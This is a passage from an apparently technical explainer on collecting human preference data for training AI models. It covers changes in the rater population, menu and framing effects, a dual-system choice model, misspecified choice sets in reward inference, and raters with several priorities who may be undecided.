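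The postal theorem requires only that the distribution of types stay the same, so individual raters can change type without violating that condition. If 10% of raters switch from type A to type B and another 10% switch from B to A, the distribution may stay the same. Methods that link one person's answers across waves require the stricter condition that each person keep the same type.

A developer can test stability by including some identical menus in every wave. Suppose 1,000 raters answer a comparison in spring and another 1,000 answer it in autumn, with the same wording and format. If 70% choose A in spring, a change of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating several comparisons makes a better test, because the share choosing A could stay at 70% even if most raters mildly preferred A in spring and were split in autumn between those who always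 choose A and those who always choose B. If the mix of countries has changed but the distribution of preferences within each country has not, the developer can reweight the answers by country.

Quality checks can change the population as well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a developer introduced such a filter between two waves, the raters' values would seem to have changed.

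The most reliable solution is to offer all the menus in the same wave and assign them at random, as in the waiting-time task. If the menus come from different years or projects, menus shared across them can reveal some changes, but the analyst has to assume there were no others.

### When the menu changes what people want

Suppose a developer adds a third response that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. If this makes A more popular, the result is an attraction effect. In a compromise effect, one of the original options becomes more popular because the new option makes it look like a middle course. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes both as classic findings about human choice.

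A strong attraction effect is easy to detect. If everyone has a fixed ranking, adding a third option can't raise A's share. A rise from 50% to 60% would therefore rule out every population with fixed rankings, as long as the developer assigned the menus at random. Weaker effects can go unnoticed. If A's share falls to 45% and B's to 35%, perhaps A benefited from the comparison, or more of B's supporters than A's liked the new option best.

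The form of a question can also affect people's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues review older experiments in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher rating, or reacted differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". A developer who combines ratings with choices, or changes the wording between menus, may mistake such effects for differences in value. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) isolates one change of format by collecting ratings of the same PRISM responses as text and as speech. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests whether replacing C with D in a menu of A, B and C reverses the order of A and B. The judges were language models, but a developer could run the same test with people.

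Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, use the change from two options to three to separate considered preferences from impulse. In their model, a person deliberates with probability α and picks the best option on the menu according to a fixed ranking. Otherwise the person acts on impulse, and each option attracts choices in proportion to a weight w, which may reflect how eye-catching it is. The probability of choosing x is therefore

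(1 − α) × w(x)/(total weight on the menu) + α if x is the best option on the menu

and without the final α if it is not. The table shows choices from one of their examples, with the options renamed.

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 60% | |
| A and C | 40% | | 60% |
| B and C | | 60% | 40% |
| A, B and C | 31.4% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

A is the least popular option on every menu that includes it, yet the model implies that it is the best. Adding C raises the odds of A against B from 0.67 to 0.92. If all choices were impulsive, these odds would not change. They rise because A still gets every deliberate choice, while the impulsive choices are now spread over three options. Adding B raises the odds of A against C in the same way. Adding A lowers the odds of B against C from 1.5 to 1, because B is no longer the best option on the menu. In this model, only the ranking A, B,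 C produces all three changes. The choices also identify α as 20% and the impulse weights as 1, 3 and 3, up to scale.

The model's predictions can be tested against data. For example, adding a fourth option that has the same impulse weight as B and ranks last should make A the most popular of the four, with 28% of choices.

But the choices in the table don't show that anyone acted on impulse. They fit equally well with a population whose rankings are fixed, where 31% of people rank A first and 51% rank it last. In that case, a developer who took A to be everyone's considered preference would give most people their last choice. One test is to give randomly chosen raters more time. If raters are acting on impulse and extra time makes them deliberate more, A's share should rise.

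A developer can keep wording, order and format the same across menus, or randomise them, but can't remove every influence of one option on another. Tests can reveal some of these influences, but the developer still has to assume which choice reflects the person's real preference.

### What raters thought they were choosing

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In its introductory example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

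Simulated people demonstrated routes through a grid with patches of lava, and simulated robots inferred a reward from those routes. The table shows the average reward a robot lost by being wrong about the menu. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Person had the best option | Person lacked the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | 0.04 | Not possible |
| Too many | −0.04 | 0.23 |
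| Some missing and some extra | −0.001 | 2.06 |

In all five cases the median loss was zero, so the average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses. In the worst of these, the person knew only poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected shorter, safer routes, and concluded that they liked lava and long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few. This would avoid many of the worst errors, but the same assumption misled the robot in the peanut example. It is safer to find out what the person noticed. A developer can keep responses short, record what appeared on the screen and ask raters a question about each response. A choice outside the assumed menu proves the assumption wrong. But even if every choice falls within the menu, raters may have overlooked some of the options,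 as the insurance customers did.

Raters may also answer a different question than the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the difference, because each rater could answer consistently. Raters also respond to features they weren't supposed to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them and judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Clear definitions and several questions about each criterion can reduce the ambiguity, but the analyst still has to assume that raters understand the words the same way.

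### People with several priorities

A rater might want a model to draw its examples from many countries. No single comparison can express this wish, because whether the next example should come from France or Kenya depends on the examples the model uses elsewhere. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study such preferences over decision rules, which specify what a system should do in every case. In their model, a person has several priorities, and priority j has a weight ωⱼ and gives rule F a utility uⱼ(F). To answer a question about one case, the person considers how changing the rule in that case would change each priority's utility, given every possible way of handling the other cases.

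Suppose a rule must assign two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to the rater's cousin or to a stranger. The rater puts a weight of 90% on equality and 10% on family. Equality favours giving the first good to whoever doesn't get the second. If the rater treats all possible rules for the second good alike, the equality considerations cancel out, and only family loyalty affects who should get the first. The same happens when the rater considers the second good.

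A developer who relied on these answers would give both goods to the cousin. On a scale from 0 to 1, that rule scores 0.10 by the rater's own priorities, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out this way in every case, no number of such comparisons can identify its weight. The developer could instead ask about whole patterns of decisions, or tell the rater who will receive the other good. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities directly.

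Even priorities that apply to one case at a time can leave someone undecided. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for A and the evidence for B separately. If the combined total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total reaches the threshold but the difference is small relative to it, the person is in conflict. For example, with both thresholds at 0.25, evidence of 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B produces conflict, while 0.05 for A and nothing for B produces indifference. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat them identically.

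Undecided people who must answer may toss a coin, as Saravanan and colleagues assume, or choose in some other way. Flanigan and Si simulated people who chose among candidates with five features and resolved indecision in one of three ways. The table shows how much of the available utility the learned rule lost.

| How people resolve indecision | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
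| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choosing the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Allowing people to report indecision also made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the five weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers and 0.16 when people had to choose and their choices had exactly the kind of noise the learner expected. A single button for indecision worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference.

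These savings may be smaller in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, while real raters might press the button to avoid a difficult choice. The learner also picked each question to be as informative as possible, and the extra button might help less with randomly chosen questions.
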